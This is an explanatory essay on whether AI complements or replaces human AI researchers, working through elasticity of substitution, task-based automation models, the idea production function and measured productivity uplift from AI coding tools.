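# Does AI complement or replace human AI researchers, and what happens to the speed of AI progress when it replaces them

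## What complements and substitutes mean in AI research

AI research is the work of designing, training and testing artificial intelligence systems. Until the mid-2020s, people did almost all of it. AI systems now write a large part of the code at the companies that build them and run some of the experiments, so AI helps improve itself. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described its extreme form, in which a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines. He wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow.

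Good's conclusion depends on premises he didn't state. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it can fail: improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, or the self-improvement loop may depend on something that stays scarce. Human researchers are an obvious candidate. While AI can do only part of the research, people have to do the rest, and abundant, cheap AI work may make each of them more valuable. Once AI can do nearly all of the research, additional AI work substitutes for people, and the number of human researchers no longer limits the pace.

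Economists call inputs complements if they limit each other and substitutes if they can replace each other. But people use the words in at least three different senses, and much of the disagreement about AI research comes from mixing up those senses.

### What goes in and what comes out

The inputs to AI research include human researchers (L) and AI labour (K). AI labour is the research work that AI systems do, measured in researcher-equivalents, so one unit is the work of one person. It runs on inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models, but it can grow without more chips because a better model gets more research out of the same ones. Public figures on the cost of AI labour are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of research budgets goes to inference, though they cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going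 to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

Experiment compute (E) is the computing power used to test ideas. To test a proposed change to how a model learns, for example, a laboratory trains one small model with the change and another without it, then compares them. This takes chips whether a person or an AI system proposed the change. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work of this broad kind, meaning training that did not directly shape a released model, and 10% went to final training runs.

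The output is algorithmic efficiency (A), the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, A has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues report that the cost of matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Efficiency differs from capability, since a company can also build a more capable model by using more compute with the same method.

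Most economic models then combine all the inputs into a single number, research effort (R). This is convenient but can mislead. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If research effort is just a sum of efficiency units, then some number of first-year computer-science students must do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same assumption implies that enough copies of a weak model can replace a strong one.

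### The elasticity of substitution

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs unchanged. The marginal product of a researcher is the extra research a laboratory would get by hiring one more.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to AI labour, a laboratory that wants the same output at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of AI labour to researchers by σ%. If σ is zero, the ratio stays the same because the inputs only work in fixed proportions. If σ is infinite, the smallest price difference makes the laboratory switch entirely to the cheaper input.

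The standard formula with a constant σ, which Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, sets out for labour and capital, is

Y = [aL^ρ + (1−a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ).

Here Y is output, a is the weight on people, and ρ is another way of expressing σ. ρ ranges from minus infinity (fixed proportions) through 0 (σ = 1) to 1 (perfect substitutes). At ρ = 0 the formula becomes L^a × K^(1−a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

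In an example with equal weights, one researcher and one unit of AI labour, output is 1 whatever σ is, and the researcher's marginal product is 0.5. AI labour then increases a hundredfold.

| σ | ρ | Output | Marginal product of a researcher | Researchers' share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9% |
| infinite | 1 | 50.5 | 0.5 | 1% |

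The last column is the marginal product of people multiplied by the number of people, divided by output. This equals the share of the research budget that people would get if the laboratory paid every input its marginal product.

With σ = 0.5 and only one researcher, output can never exceed 2, however much AI labour is added. Ten units of AI labour already bring output to 1.82, and the next ninety add only 0.16. With σ = 1 or above, output has no ceiling. This is why σ = 1 is the usual dividing line between complements and substitutes, and why it matters for whether a shortage of people can hold AI research back.

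But the fourth column shows that the researcher's marginal product never falls. At σ = 2, where the inputs are substitutes by that definition, it rises by a factor of five and a half. It stays the same only when the inputs are perfect substitutes. The researcher's share does fall above σ = 1, though. Concluding that researchers must be losing value because AI is a "substitute" for them confuses a falling share with a falling marginal product.

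*Modeling Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) puts most estimates of σ for capital and labour in the whole economy between 0.5 and 1, with some recent work above 1. Those estimates are for ordinary equipment in factories and offices, and it would be rash to assume they apply to AI systems in a laboratory. The formula also assumes that σ is constant, which it need not be, and Hamermesh recommends more flexible forms for empirical work with just two inputs. This matters in AI research because an estimate from a time when AI did a tenth of the work may be a poor guide to a time when AI does most of it.

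### Within a task, between tasks, and in the whole laboratory

Research consists of many tasks, such as reading papers, proposing experiments, writing code, finding out why a training run failed, and deciding which result to believe. AI substitutes for a person within a task when it can do that task in the person's place. Acemoglu and Restrepo use a simple model of this. In a task that machines can do, output is the sum of the machines' work and the people's work, so the two are perfect substitutes. In any other task, only people's work adds to output. Tadepalli applies the same assumption to AI research.

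Substitution between tasks is the extent to which a laboratory can make up for too little of one kind of work with more of another. Ten times as much code does little to make up for a badly chosen experiment, so Tadepalli sets the elasticity between tasks below 1. In both models, if machines are plentiful enough that nobody uses people for a task machines can do, the aggregate elasticity between machines and people equals the elasticity *between* tasks, even though machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task. An AI system can therefore replace people perfectly in every task it performs and still complement them in research as a whole.

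A research director deciding whether to hire needs to know whether one more researcher adds more or less now that there is more AI. Economists call two inputs q-complements (q for quantity) when more of one raises the marginal product of the other. The inputs are q-complements in every row of the table except the last, including the row where σ = 2.

Suppose a laboratory adopts an AI tool that replaces people at debugging. The tool doesn't help choose experiments, so that choice becomes the new bottleneck. The laboratory may well want to hire more people, since each of them can now spend the whole day choosing experiments. "AI replaces researchers" and "AI complements researchers" are then both true of this laboratory, the first for debugging and the second for choosing experiments.

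### Why more of the same AI does not make people less valuable

The fourth column of the table never falls below its starting value of 0.5. It would also stay at or above its starting value under any other formula with two inputs and constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles the output), as long as extra AI labour has diminishing or constant returns. Trammell and Korinek (2023) give a two-line proof in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the growth literature.

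Write F_L and F_K for the two marginal products. Under constant returns, the marginal products times the quantities add up to the whole of output:

L·F_L + K·F_K = Y.

Now add a little AI labour and ask how each side changes. The right side rises by F_K, by definition. The left side rises by F_K as well, plus two further terms for the changes in the marginal products themselves. Those two terms must therefore cancel:

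L × (change in F_L) + K × (change in F_K) = 0.

Diminishing returns mean that the marginal product of AI labour falls or stays level as there is more of it. The marginal product of people then has to rise or stay level, because AI and people are the only inputs here and all the output is credited to one or the other.

AI can make researchers less valuable only if it changes the production function itself. Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish the "deepening" of automation, in which machines get better or cheaper at tasks they already do, from its extension to tasks that people did before. Deepening has the same effect as adding AI labour, and always raises the marginal value of human work. Extension raises output, which makes the remaining human work more valuable, but it also crowds the same number of people into fewer tasks, which makes their work less valuable. The second effect can outweigh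 the first, most likely when the machine is only slightly better than the person it displaces, because output then rises little. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so".

In AI research, a cheaper coding model with unchanged abilities should raise the value of researchers, whereas a model that starts to choose experiments might lower it. Model releases usually combine lower prices with new abilities, which makes the two effects hard to separate in the data.

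One of the proof's two weaknesses is that it treats people as a single input. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration, which does not lower the existing population's total wages but can lower the wages of workers whose skills are closest to the newcomers'. A laboratory could likewise pay more for research judgement and less for routine engineering.

The other weak point is more serious here, because AI research has a third input, experiment compute. Suppose its supply is fixed. Trammell and Korinek work through the parallel case of land, where people and machines together form one composite input with exponent α and land has the remaining exponent, 1−α. More machines then raise the marginal product of people only if α is greater than ρ. If experiment compute and the composite of people and AI each have an exponent of one half, any σ above 2 between people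 and AI means that extra AI reduces the value of a researcher, even if it takes over no new tasks. This happens because AI systems and people propose experiments for the same chips, and one more good proposal adds little to a very long list. The result that a researcher's value can fall only when AI takes over new tasks therefore holds only if experiment compute grows along with everything else.

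### From research effort to progress

All of this concerns the amount of research effort. To get from effort to the speed of AI progress takes one more equation, the idea production function. It comes from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, who wanted to explain why growth in rich countries had not sped up although the number of researchers kept rising. For AI research it reads

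dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β),

where dA/dt is the rate at which efficiency improves. It is often easier to think about proportional growth. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of R^λ × A^(−β), so effort pushes growth up and past progress drags it down.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress. If λ is below 1, the gain is smaller because researchers working in parallel partly repeat each other's work or pursue the same result. At λ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in effort speeds up progress only tenfold.

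The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ = 1, β = 1 and effort is constant at 1, efficiency rises by one unit a year, so the first doubling takes one year, the second two and the third four. To keep the doublings evenly spaced, research effort would have to double each time efficiency does. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) explains that when β is between 0 and 1, earlier ideas still help researchers make the next unit of progress, but not enough to maintain the same percentage growth.

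The main evidence that β is positive comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They calculate research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the effective number of people working on it. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as in the early 1970s. In the working-paper version (2017), they apply the method to the whole US economy, measuring research effort as spending on research and other intellectual property, deflated by the earnings of highly educated workers. They find that research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

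Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity also falls within single technologies and firms. It falls by about 5% a year for crop yields and 6.8% a year for chips, and it falls in more than 85% of the firms in their sample. They looked at this level because some growth theorists had suggested that research might stay as productive as ever within each product, and that the aggregate decline might appear only because the economy keeps adding products to work on.

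Research productivity can fall sharply even when β is low, though, and chips are the clearest case. Their research productivity fell 18-fold, but chip density doubled about twenty times over the period, so each doubling took only about 15% more research effort than the one before. That corresponds to a β of 0.2, the lowest value in the studies that Jones (2022) reviews. His estimate for the US economy as a whole is about 3 if λ is 1, so each doubling of productivity takes eight times as much research effort as the one before. For corn and soybeans, β is 6 or 7. Ideas got harder to find in every field that Bloom and colleagues looked at, but the rates differed so much that we can infer very little about AI from the general finding.

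The returns to research are the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. If growth is steady, the gain from rising effort must offset the drag from past progress, so λ times the growth rate of effort R equals β times the growth rate of efficiency A. Efficiency then grows r times as fast as effort. This means r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is about 5 for Moore's law and about one third for the US economy.

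Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, experiment compute is not a constraint, and each doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI labour those chips supply. If r is above 1, each round of progress adds more than enough research effort to produce the next, so growth accelerates without any more people or chips. If r is below 1, growth gradually slows.

We can estimate r from historical data much better than we can estimate λ and β separately. Trammell and Korinek stress this about Bloom and colleagues' estimates: the same ratio could come from two high numbers or two low ones. The separate values matter a lot if AI labour arrives suddenly. Suppose r is 1 and research effort jumps tenfold and stays there. If λ and β are both 1, progress immediately runs ten times as fast. If both are 0.1, it runs only 1.26 times as fast. Efficiency eventually ends up ten times higher than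 it would otherwise have been in both cases, but this takes far longer when λ and β are 0.1.

It is also unclear whether a λ from human research would apply to AI. Trammell and Korinek suggest it may be higher for AI, since extra human effort comes in separate brains that communicate slowly, while extra AI effort could take the form of larger and better-connected systems. They also take seriously the opposite possibility, that research needs experiments in sequence, each starting only after the previous one has produced a result. Research would then have a maximum speed that adding human or AI researchers could not raise.

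## How automating some research tasks raises, then lowers, the value of researchers

As AI improves, an extra researcher may become more or less valuable, depending on how many research tasks AI can do and how much AI labour is available to do them. The model relating these quantities comes from the economics of ordinary production, where machines take over some factory jobs and people keep the rest.

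### From factory work to AI research

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) starts from an older model by the economist Joseph Zeira. In Zeira's model, every task needs workers until someone invents a machine for it, after which one unit of machinery does the work of one worker. The tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, so continued automation should raise both the growth rate and the share of income going to the owners of machines. But US growth rates and income shares stayed roughly constant for most of the twentieth century despite automation. Aghion and colleagues therefore made the tasks complements, with σ below 1.

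Under that assumption, automating one more task spreads the existing machines over more tasks, so each automated task gets fewer of them. The workers who used to do the task move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets more people. The gain comes from these extra people, because the human tasks are the scarce ones. It is as if every worker had become more productive and some of the machines had disappeared. Aghion and colleagues note that automation raises output only if machines are plentiful enough for each automated task to get more of them than each remaining task gets workers.

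The paper then applies the model to research, where machines already sequence genomes, analyse data and solve equations. As machines take over more tasks, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer, so the human work on each remaining task can grow exponentially without new hires.

Tadepalli adapts the model to AI research. AI labour, written X, replaces machinery in the model and substitutes perfectly for people in the tasks it can do. The automated share α weights each task by the hours a person needs for it. This share therefore differs from both the share of code that AI writes and the share of today's working day that AI could take over. Once people have moved to tasks that AI can't do, they may spend the whole day on them, even if α is 0.8.

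A laboratory that wants as much research as possible will spread its AI labour evenly over the automated tasks and its people evenly over the others, because the scarcest work holds back everything else. Each automated task then gets X/α of AI labour, and each human-only task gets L/(1−α) of human labour. Combining the tasks with elasticity σ gives Tadepalli's formula for research capacity, the largest research effort the laboratory can get from its people and AI:

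R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) if α ≤ α*,

R = L + X if α ≥ α*,

where α* = X/(L + X).

As α rises, AI labour per automated task falls and human labour per remaining task rises, until the two are equal at α*. If α rose further and researchers stayed where they were, automated tasks would get less labour than the others. Some researchers therefore join AI on the automated tasks, until every task gets the same amount of labour, L + X. From then on, a unit of human labour contributes as much as a unit of AI labour.

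When the share of tasks automated is below α*, people and AI labour are complements in the laboratory as a whole, with elasticity σ. Above α*, they are perfect substitutes, and automating more tasks adds nothing. With nine units of AI labour per researcher, α* is 90%. Aghion and colleagues assumed in their model that the share always stays below α*, while Tadepalli works out what happens when it doesn't.

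### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and AI labour equal to 900 more, and σ is 0.5. Counting in hundreds, L = 1 and X = 9. The formula then simplifies to

R = 1 / [α²/X + (1−α)²/L].

The table applies it to four values of α. The numbers are an illustrative calculation with Tadepalli's formula, not estimates for any real laboratory.

| Automated share α | AI labour per automated task | Human labour per remaining task | Output R | Marginal product of a researcher | Marginal product of AI labour | Human share of output |
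| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.04 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 12.9 | 3.3 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 0.29 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10% |

When AI can do half the tasks, one more researcher adds as much research as 3.2 researchers did before AI. At 70% of tasks, the figure is 4.3. At 90%, it is back to 1 and stays there as AI takes over more tasks.

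To see why it rises and then falls, it helps to write out the researcher's marginal product. Below α* it equals

[R ÷ (L/(1−α))]^(1/σ),

which is the laboratory's output divided by the human labour in each remaining task, raised to a power (here, squared). Automation raises both numbers. Up to α = 0.5, output grows to 3.6 while human labour per remaining task only doubles, so the ratio is 1.8 and its square is 3.2. Later, people crowd into the remaining tasks faster than output grows. At α = 0.9 both numbers are 10, and the ratio is 1.

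The peak comes at α = 0.68, when people still account for about two thirds of output. Automating more tasks, from 68% to 90%, therefore lowers the value of researchers even though σ is below 1. A fall in the value of a laboratory's researchers wouldn't by itself show that AI had become a general substitute for them.

The value of AI labour changes even more. At α = 0.5, an extra unit adds only 0.04, because AI already has plenty of capacity for the few tasks it can do. At α = 0.9, an extra unit adds 1, which is 25 times as much. Above α*, a researcher and a unit of AI labour each add 1, so the laboratory has a reason to hire a researcher only if the researcher costs no more than a unit of AI labour.

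Which regime a laboratory is in depends on the amount of AI labour as well as the automated share. Suppose AI labour were 99 instead of 9. At α = 0.9, a researcher's marginal product would be 30, its peak, instead of 1, and the threshold would move to 99%. More AI labour makes the peak higher and later and the fall steeper. A finding that AI can do 90% of AI research would therefore be compatible with researchers being worth thirty times as much as before, or exactly as much. To tell which, we would also need to know the ratio of AI labour to people. Tadepalli's conditions for self-sustaining acceleration concern how fast both quantities grow.

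### The ceiling that human-only tasks impose

Suppose AI labour becomes so abundant that its amount no longer matters. Since σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, and X raised to a negative power shrinks to zero as X grows. Only the human term in the formula is left:

[(1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ)).

This is the most research a laboratory with L people can do at a given α, however many AI systems it runs. The table gives this maximum for one unit of researchers.

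| σ | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 18 | 316 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.61 | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

The last tasks matter most because the ceiling depends on the share of tasks that AI can't do. At σ = 0.5, halving that share quadruples the ceiling. Going from no automation to 50% halves the share, and so does going from 98% to 99%, so one percentage point near the end multiplies the ceiling by as much as the first fifty did. A laboratory could spend years automating most of its work with modest results, then see a very large change from automating a small remainder, provided it had enough AI labour to take advantage of the higher ceiling.

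Output also can't exceed L + X, so the ceiling of 100 at α = 0.9 is irrelevant to the laboratory in the worked example, which has only 10 units of labour in all. At α = 0.5, however, the ceiling is 4 and the laboratory already produces 3.6. Ten times as much AI labour would raise that only to 3.96. The laboratory would gain far more by extending the range of tasks AI can do or by hiring more researchers.

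The ceiling depends heavily on σ. At 99% automation, it is 100 if tasks only work in fixed proportions and about 134,000 at σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli takes from an economic model by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Models of AI-driven growth usually put σ between 0.5 and 0.67. Tadepalli notes that this range comes from estimates for capital and labour in the whole economy, not from measurements of how tasks fit together in AI research.

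### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up more of it. Farming is the usual example. Food became so cheap to produce that people spent less of their income on it and more on services whose productivity hardly improved. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Economic growth then depends more on the essential industries that are hard to improve than on those that improve quickly.

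The worked example has the same pattern. At α = 0.5, a tenfold increase in AI labour reduces AI's share of the value of research output from 10% to about 1%, because the half of the work that AI doesn't do has hardly grown.

Aghion and colleagues found that this can go on almost indefinitely. In one simulation, a constant fraction of the remaining tasks becomes automatable every year, so the automated share of the economy approaches 100%. But machines' share of income levels off at about a third, and people keep earning the rest by doing an ever-smaller share of the tasks. If automation is too fast, however, machines' share of income also approaches 100%.

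In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) uses this reasoning to argue that AI will speed up economic growth only gradually. He calls the remaining human tasks weak links. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

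In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones gives a rule of thumb: unlimited output of one task raises GDP by about that task's share of GDP. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer. More exactly, output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s), where s is the task's share. That version holds only if σ is 0.5. The general factor is

(1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)),

which follows from the expression for each task's share of income in the model of Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* The difference is trivial for software but not for larger shares. If s is one half, output doubles at σ = 0.5. Jones has calculated that replacing all cognitive labour, about half of all inputs, would raise GDP by only 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of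 the journal that published his essay. The general factor gives 19% if σ is 0.2.

Tadepalli's ceiling is higher than Jones's factor because it includes the gain from moving people out of automated tasks and into the remaining ones. If AI does half the tasks without limit and σ is 0.5, Jones's factor is 2, while Tadepalli's formula gives 4. In Jones's calculation, nobody changes jobs. Output doubles because half the tasks are no longer a constraint, and the people who used to do those tasks add nothing further. If they all move to the other half, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and output doubles again. In general, Tadepalli's ceiling is Jones's factor, with α in place of s, multiplied by 1/(1−α) to account for the people who move.

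Weak links limit output much less if researchers move to them, which weakens the case for scepticism about rapid progress. According to Jones's slides, making 17 out of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. With 20 equal links and σ = 0.2, output rises by a factor of only 1.6 if no researchers move, but by a factor of 11 if they all move to the three weak links. At σ = 0.5, the factors are 6.7 and 44. Weak links keep output finite, but the increase in the speed of AI research could still be very large.

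Jones thinks growth may well accelerate, but only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, which takes decades in his simulations with Tonetti. Some of the disagreement is therefore about when this automation will happen. In a critical blog post, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects it to come earlier and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

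In another set of slides, Jones applies the model to wages. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised medical schools to stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than people. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones argues that this is because reading scans is only part of the job, and that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise its pay, while automating all of them lowers it. The worked example follows the same pattern, with a researcher's marginal product at 4 when α = 0.75 and at 1 from α = 0.9 onwards. But radiology is weak evidence for this mechanism, because an ageing population needs more scans with or without AI, and the law may require a doctor to sign the report.

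### Doing the remaining work better

In Tadepalli's model, people who leave an automated task produce more of something else. In practice, a researcher who no longer has to debug code might instead run the same number of experiments but choose them more carefully.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models this possibility. The name refers to the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer that the accident partly inspired. In the model, multiplying the qualities of the tasks gives the quality of the product, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. Each worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over a task, the worker spends more time on each remaining task and does it better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

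Automating one step of an experiment can improve the whole even if the machine does that step worse than the researcher did. Suppose a researcher divides a day equally among four steps, the quality of each step is proportional to the time spent on it, and the experiment's value is the product of the four qualities. If a machine takes over one step, the researcher can spend a third of the day on each of the others instead of a quarter, which makes the product of those three qualities about 2.4 times as high. The laboratory therefore gains as long as the machine does its step more than about 42% as well as the researcher did.

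Each further step requires a better machine. It breaks even at 59% of the researcher's original quality on the next step and at 100% on the one after that. By then, the researcher spends the whole day on the last step and does it four times as well as at the start, so a machine has to be four times as good as the researcher originally was. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the machine still has to be twice as good. Automating the easy tasks therefore makes people harder to replace in the last one, unlike in Tadepalli's model, where AI can either do a task or it can't, regardless of people's efforts on other tasks.

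Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the gain from automating one task depends on what happens to the others, so a laboratory may have to automate several at once for any of it to be worthwhile, even if the machines improve smoothly. Workers' income can rise while automation is partial, because the tasks people still do become more valuable when machines do the others well. They also conclude that if tasks are complements, the usual indices of "exposure" to AI, which add up the tasks AI could do in each occupation, overstate how many people AI will displace.

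These results are theoretical, and the focus mechanism depends on how much better people get at a task when they have more time for it. The gain may be large for code review. I expect a smaller gain for choosing research directions, where a second day of thinking probably adds less than the first, and an experimental result may add more than either day.

### Where the task model is weakest

Treating each task as either fully automated or not automated at all is a drastic simplification. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) treats automation within a task as a matter of degree. Getting an AI system to do a task fairly well is often cheap, but the last few points of accuracy cost disproportionately more. A firm may therefore save the most by automating part of a task and leaving the rest to people. Li and colleagues tested this on computer vision,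 using scaling experiments and a survey of 3,778 experts. They found that individual firms could profitably automate about 11% of the work exposed to computer vision, measured by what they pay for it, mostly by automating tasks partially.

The task model can account for this if tasks are divided more finely, so that writing a program counts as automated and checking it as human-only. If people had to do 5% of the work in every task, α would stop at 0.95 and, at σ = 0.5, research could never exceed 400 times what the same people could do alone. But it is doubtful that tasks divide so cleanly, because checking a program properly can require working out most of what it took to write it. The 11% figure, on the other hand, may be a poor guide to AI companies. Li and colleagues find that automation goes much further when many users share the cost of developing a system, and an AI company sells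 the same models it uses for its own research to millions of customers.

A less obvious assumption is that people can move freely between tasks and are equally good at all of them. An engineer who is excellent at speeding up training runs may not be especially good at deciding which runs are worth doing. If nobody can move between tasks, most of the gain disappears. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling falls from 4, 100 and 10,000 to 2, 10 and 100 for α of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. The gains in value would also go entirely to the people who already do the human-only tasks. Real laboratories are probably somewhere between these two extremes, but I don't know of any measurements that show where.

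The model also has a fixed list of tasks. Aghion and colleagues describe other work by Acemoglu and Restrepo that allows for new ones. If people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones, the automated share stays constant. In AI research, this could keep a laboratory below α* indefinitely. Jones and Tonetti leave out new tasks on purpose. They argue that when tasks are complements, adding one can easily reduce output, because the new task can hold up the rest. They treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, such as tilling with a tractor instead of by hand.

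That works well for tilling, but using AI researchers creates the new task of supervising them. Suppose the laboratory in the worked example has reached α* = 0.9 and then finds that people have to check what the AI systems do, which adds human-only work equal to a tenth of the original total. Output falls from 10 to 7.7, and a researcher's marginal product rises from 1 to 2.4, so people and AI are complements again. How long this lasts depends on whether AI systems can take over the checking and whether the laboratory trusts them to check each other.

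Tadepalli divides research into tasks to avoid treating quality and quantity as interchangeable in research as a whole, but they are still interchangeable within each automated task. An AI system that does a task brilliantly is treated as equivalent to one that does it adequately at low cost. Tadepalli acknowledges this and finds it more acceptable at the level of a single task. That seems right for running experiments or fixing bugs. But for proposing new architectures, the assumption is about as implausible as it is for research as a whole, since a thousand adequate proposals may not include the one that matters, and somebody still has to choose among them.

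If more AI work can't make up for lower quality, a laboratory will keep its best people on some tasks that AI can technically do. The effective α is then lower than a list of AI's abilities would suggest, and researchers' value falls later. The assumption that quantity can make up for quality also affects how the model treats research taste, meaning judgement about which ideas are worth testing. An AI system with better taste than any person counts only as a cheaper way of doing that one task. Tadepalli points out that this leaves out an acceleration driven by superhuman taste, which features prominently in some forecasts of very fast AI progress.

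## How much AI raises the output of the researchers who use it

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises the output of people who work with it. At an uplift of 2, one researcher with AI gets as much done as two researchers without it. Nearly all the measurements are of programming, which is easy to time and count, but AI researchers also spend much of their week planning experiments and interpreting results. Estimates for the year to spring 2026 range from almost no gain to a factor of four or more. Much of the variation is due to people measuring different things.

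### Trials that withheld AI at random

The most rigorous evidence, which is also the oldest, comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks from their own open-source projects, at about two hours a task. Each programmer listed the tasks before a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed on each one. Fixing the tasks in advance avoids a problem with measuring output by lines of code or number of changes. AI can lead people to write longer code or split one change into several, so those counts may go up without anyone getting more done.

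The tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had forecast a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists a 38% cut.

The measured slowdown is now out of date. The programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models that Anthropic has since replaced several times. The setting was also hard for AI, because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the programmers had worked on them for five years on average. Only 44% had used Cursor before. The study had just 16 programmers, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39% more time. The finding that programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed is less dated. They had just done the same kind of work with and without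 AI, and they still thought it had made them faster.

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a follow-up trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the size of the effect.

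The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to take part. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

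These refusals probably removed the tasks and people with the largest gains, so METR regards its estimates as likely lower bounds. The forum post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* adjusts for the missing tasks and people, using assumptions chosen to favour large effects, and estimates a speedup of about 20%. But the adjustment extrapolates from tasks that people were willing to submit, so it can't rule out a much larger gain on the ones they kept back.

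The refusals are also some evidence. Professionals who turn down paid work on their own projects because they would have to do half of it without AI must value AI a good deal. But they could be wrong about how much faster it makes them, and working without it may simply have become unpleasant. One participant compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

### What the users report

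If people won't work without AI, the easiest alternative is to ask them what difference it makes. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked separately about speed (how long the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful work the person now delivers). One value question was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them.

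The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for each of the three value questions. METR had expected the speed answers to be higher, because people use AI to do quickly things that hardly matter, such as making an interactive dashboard for data they could have read from a table. If anything, METR was surprised that the gap wasn't wider.

There are good reasons to discount these answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to do so. METR's employees, who know how badly programmers judged themselves in the first trial, reported lower gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated. The median respondent also put the gain at 1.3 for March 2025,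 during METR's first trial, which measured a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the difference gives some reason to doubt the figure of 2 that the same respondents gave for March 2026.

Anthropic's staff report a larger gain. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was then using internally. The median respondent claimed about four times the output they would have had without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Anthropic thinks the true number was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, but it finds the general picture plausible.

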